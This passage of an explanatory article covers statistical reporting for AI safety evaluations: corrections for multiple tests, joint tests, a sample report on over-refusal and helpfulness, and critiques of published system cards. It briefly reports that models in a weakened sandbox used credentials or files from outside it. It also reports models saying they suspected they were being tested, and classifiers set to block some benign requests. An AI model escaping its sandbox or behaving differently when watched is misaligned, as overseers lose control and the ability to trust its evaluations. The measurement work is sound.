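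Schultzberg and colleagues prefer Bonferroni to Holm partly because Holm's confidence intervals are complicated and sometimes have infinite limits. A reasonable compromise is to report Holm-adjusted p-values next to Bonferroni intervals and to name both methods. In rare cases a metric will be significant under Holm while its Bonferroni interval includes zero, and the report should explain why.

### What the report should contain

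Chandrahas's library can produce a one-line summary with the difference, its 95% interval, the p-value, the type of test and the number of items. This format works well for one metric, but a report on several also has to state how many tests the evaluator ran, including those with no significant result. Chandrahas likewise applies the correction for multiple comparisons to every comparison made, even the unreported ones.

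The following is a short report for case A, with invented data as before.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Systems | Old and new model with the same settings and no external safeguards |
| Planned claims | Neither metric worsened by more than its margin. If a metric changed, which one and in which direction |
| All metrics tested | Refusal rate and helpfulness from 1 to 5. Harmful compliance not tested |
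| Prompts | 400 harmless prompts with borderline wording, one answer per model |
| Sampling unit | Prompts. The two models are fixed, so the results do not cover new training runs |
| Refusals | +4.0 points (33 new refusals, 17 removed), interval +0.1 to +7.9, adjusted p = 0.043 |
| Helpfulness | −0.10 points, interval −0.197 to −0.003, adjusted p = 0.043 |
| Correction | Holm for the p-values and Bonferroni for the intervals, two tests |
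| Sampling correlation | −0.8 |
| Margins | 3 points for refusals and 0.15 for helpfulness, fixed in advance. Both metrics fail |
| Joint result | T² = 5.88, p = 0.053, reported for information |
| Judge | One language model, with no correction from human labels |
| Conclusion | The new model refuses more harmless prompts and helps less. It does not meet the release rule |

The margins and the ordinary tests check different things. Helpfulness fell by 0.10 points, which is within the margin of 0.15, but it fails because the one-sided 95% bound allows a fall of up to 0.17. Refusals fail more clearly because the estimated rise is itself beyond the margin, and the bound allows a rise of up to 6.9 points.

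The evaluator reports the joint result even though it was not significant and the conclusion does not rely on it. Omitting it could make readers suspect that the evaluator chose between the tests after seeing the results. The plan should state which test the conclusion will rest on.

Publishing the correlation matrix $R$ matters more than choosing the perfect joint test, because readers can use it with the $z$ values to run most of the other tests themselves. The formula for $z_{\text{GLS}}$ works for a composite with any weights $\mathbf w$, and T² is $\mathbf z'R^{-1}\mathbf z$. A reader who gives refusals twice the weight the developer did can recalculate the result in a minute, which would be impossible without the correlations. Two metrics have a single correlation, which fits on one line, but ten have 45, so a longer report can put the matrix in a data file.

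The report should also include a plot of the change in helpfulness against the change in refusals. The estimate is a point, and the confidence region around it contains every pair of true changes $\boldsymbol\delta$ for which

$$n\,(\bar{\mathbf d}-\boldsymbol\delta)'S^{-1}(\bar{\mathbf d}-\boldsymbol\delta) \le 5.99 .$$

This is an ellipse, and the widest intervals in the earlier table show how far it extends along each axis. In case A, the ellipse is centred at +4 points for refusals and −0.10 for helpfulness. It slopes downwards to the right, and the origin, which represents no change, lies just inside its edge. In case B, the intervals for both metrics include zero, but the origin is well outside the ellipse. The plots show why the separate and joint tests disagree. Lines at the two margins would show how much of the ellipse lies in the acceptable region. For more than two metrics, the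 evaluator can draw a plot for each pair that matters, such as over-refusal against harmful compliance.

### What developers publish

The system cards Anthropic publishes with its models have long reported over-refusal and harmlessness as separate metrics. The August 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1 gives an over-refusal rate of 0.08% (± 0.09%), compared with 0.05% (± 0.07%) for Claude Opus 4. The rate of harmless responses to violating requests rose from 97.27% to 98.76%.

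The margins are useful, though they allow negative refusal rates, which are impossible. If they are ordinary 95% margins, each rate comes from about 4,000 answers, and one model refused roughly three times and the other twice. Over-refusal rose by 0.03 points, with a rough interval from −0.08 to +0.14 if the two samples are treated as independent. That would support the useful claim that over-refusal on these prompts probably did not rise by more than about 0.15 points. Readers have to work this out themselves because the table gives an interval for each model but not for the difference. A paired analysis would be more precise.

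The summaries of more recent cards describe each metric in words. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model performs "comparably" to Opus 4.8, with high harmless response rates and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the harmlessness results as mixed compared with Mythos 5. It also says that it chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable's cybersecurity classifiers, knowing that they would block some benign requests, a trade-off that a composite score would hide.

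The summary for Opus 5.5 is more detailed. The model rarely over-refused, but its harmless response rate was slightly lower than Opus 5's, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations it improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. As an agent, it had the highest rate of helping with benign and dual-use security tasks among the tested models, and the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests. Separate reporting works well here because the average change across these metrics could have been near zero, and a joint test would only have confirmed that the new model differs from the old one.

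Describing results as "comparable" in these summaries is a claim of equivalence, so it needs a stated margin. The Opus 5.5 summary also describes a slightly lower election-integrity result as "within the margin of error", which means only that the data are compatible with no change. They may be equally compatible with a fall that Anthropic would not accept. With so many categories, chance will produce some small improvements and regressions, and readers need to know the number of tests to judge how many.

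Some published figures are precise enough to need little further analysis. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated test environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. If the scenarios are independent, the difference between the first two models has a margin of error of more than one percentage point, so the results don't show which of the two has the lower rate. The drop from 21% is far too large to be due to chance.

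Even a precise estimate of the fall leaves its meaning uncertain. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, a problem that no correction for multiple testing addresses.

The claim of 55% fewer blocks means little without the starting rate. Blocks could have fallen from 2% of requests to 0.9%, or from 0.2% to 0.09%, and the first change would affect ten times as many requests. A report that gives a relative change should also give the difference in percentage points.

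The blog post *GPT 5.5* by thezvi discusses one test on which GPT-5.2-Thinking scored 97.1%, GPT-5.4-Thinking 99.8% and GPT-5.5 96.3%. The post criticises OpenAI for not describing exactly what the test measures. The number of prompts matters just as much, because readers who see only the percentages cannot tell whether GPT-5.5 is worse than both earlier models or only one. In an unpaired comparison, the drop from 99.8% to 96.3% would be significant with roughly 120 prompts per model, but the drop from 97.1% to 96.3% would need about 3,800.

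The same post criticises OpenAI's mental-health tests for checking only whether an answer violated a policy, not whether it helped the user. Scoring the same answers for helpfulness would fill that gap and also make it possible to estimate the correlation between the two scores.

In a later post, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes "noticeable slippage" on some of Fable 5.2's harmlessness metrics, but suspects that the model was often right and the scoring rubric wrong. Where safety permits, publishing a sample of the prompts on which the two versions differed, with both answers and the judge's scores, would let outsiders check this answer by answer.

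The post also shows why the burden of proof matters. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of the company's research progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and thezvi quotes a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The post correctly argues that Anthropic could not confidently claim to be below 2, but the interval does not show that the speed-up is above 2 either. The estimate also covered a newer internal model, so it is indirect evidence about Mythos 5.2. The conclusion depends on which side has to prove its case, and a safety threshold is easier to defend if the developer must show that the upper limit of the interval lies below it. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

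### The 16% figure and official guidance

Academic papers often contain less statistical information than these cards. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* states that only 16% of over 400 benchmark papers "report any statistics". The figure comes from Bean and colleagues' review of 445 papers, whose results section reports more narrowly that 16.0% (about 71) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 16% might therefore exclude papers that printed standard deviations without using them to compare models.

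The review covers papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, so it excludes company system cards and the most recent work. Twenty-nine experts shared the coding, with one main reviewer for each paper. Two experts coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 across all the questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The true share of benchmark papers that compare models without any measure of uncertainty could easily be several points higher or lower, but it is very likely a majority. The review did not record how many papers corrected for multiple metrics or tested them jointly. If only statistical tests count, that number can only be smaller than the number of papers that reported any uncertainty.

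Arawjo reports that proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals and for measures against errors by language-model judges. In Arawjo's view, such guidelines often do not recommend specific methods, so evaluators have to choose their own. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy, and a report should state which of the two its confidence intervals refer to.

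Bean and colleagues, whose institutions include the UK AI Security Institute, offer a more concrete checklist. They ask authors to report the sample size, justify the statistical power and give an uncertainty estimate for every primary score. If a benchmark covers a concept with several parts, such as safety, they ask authors to measure each part separately. The checklist omits the correlation between those parts and the number of tests run, so an evaluator of several behaviours would have to add both. Bean and colleagues suggest including the completed checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for every skipped item.
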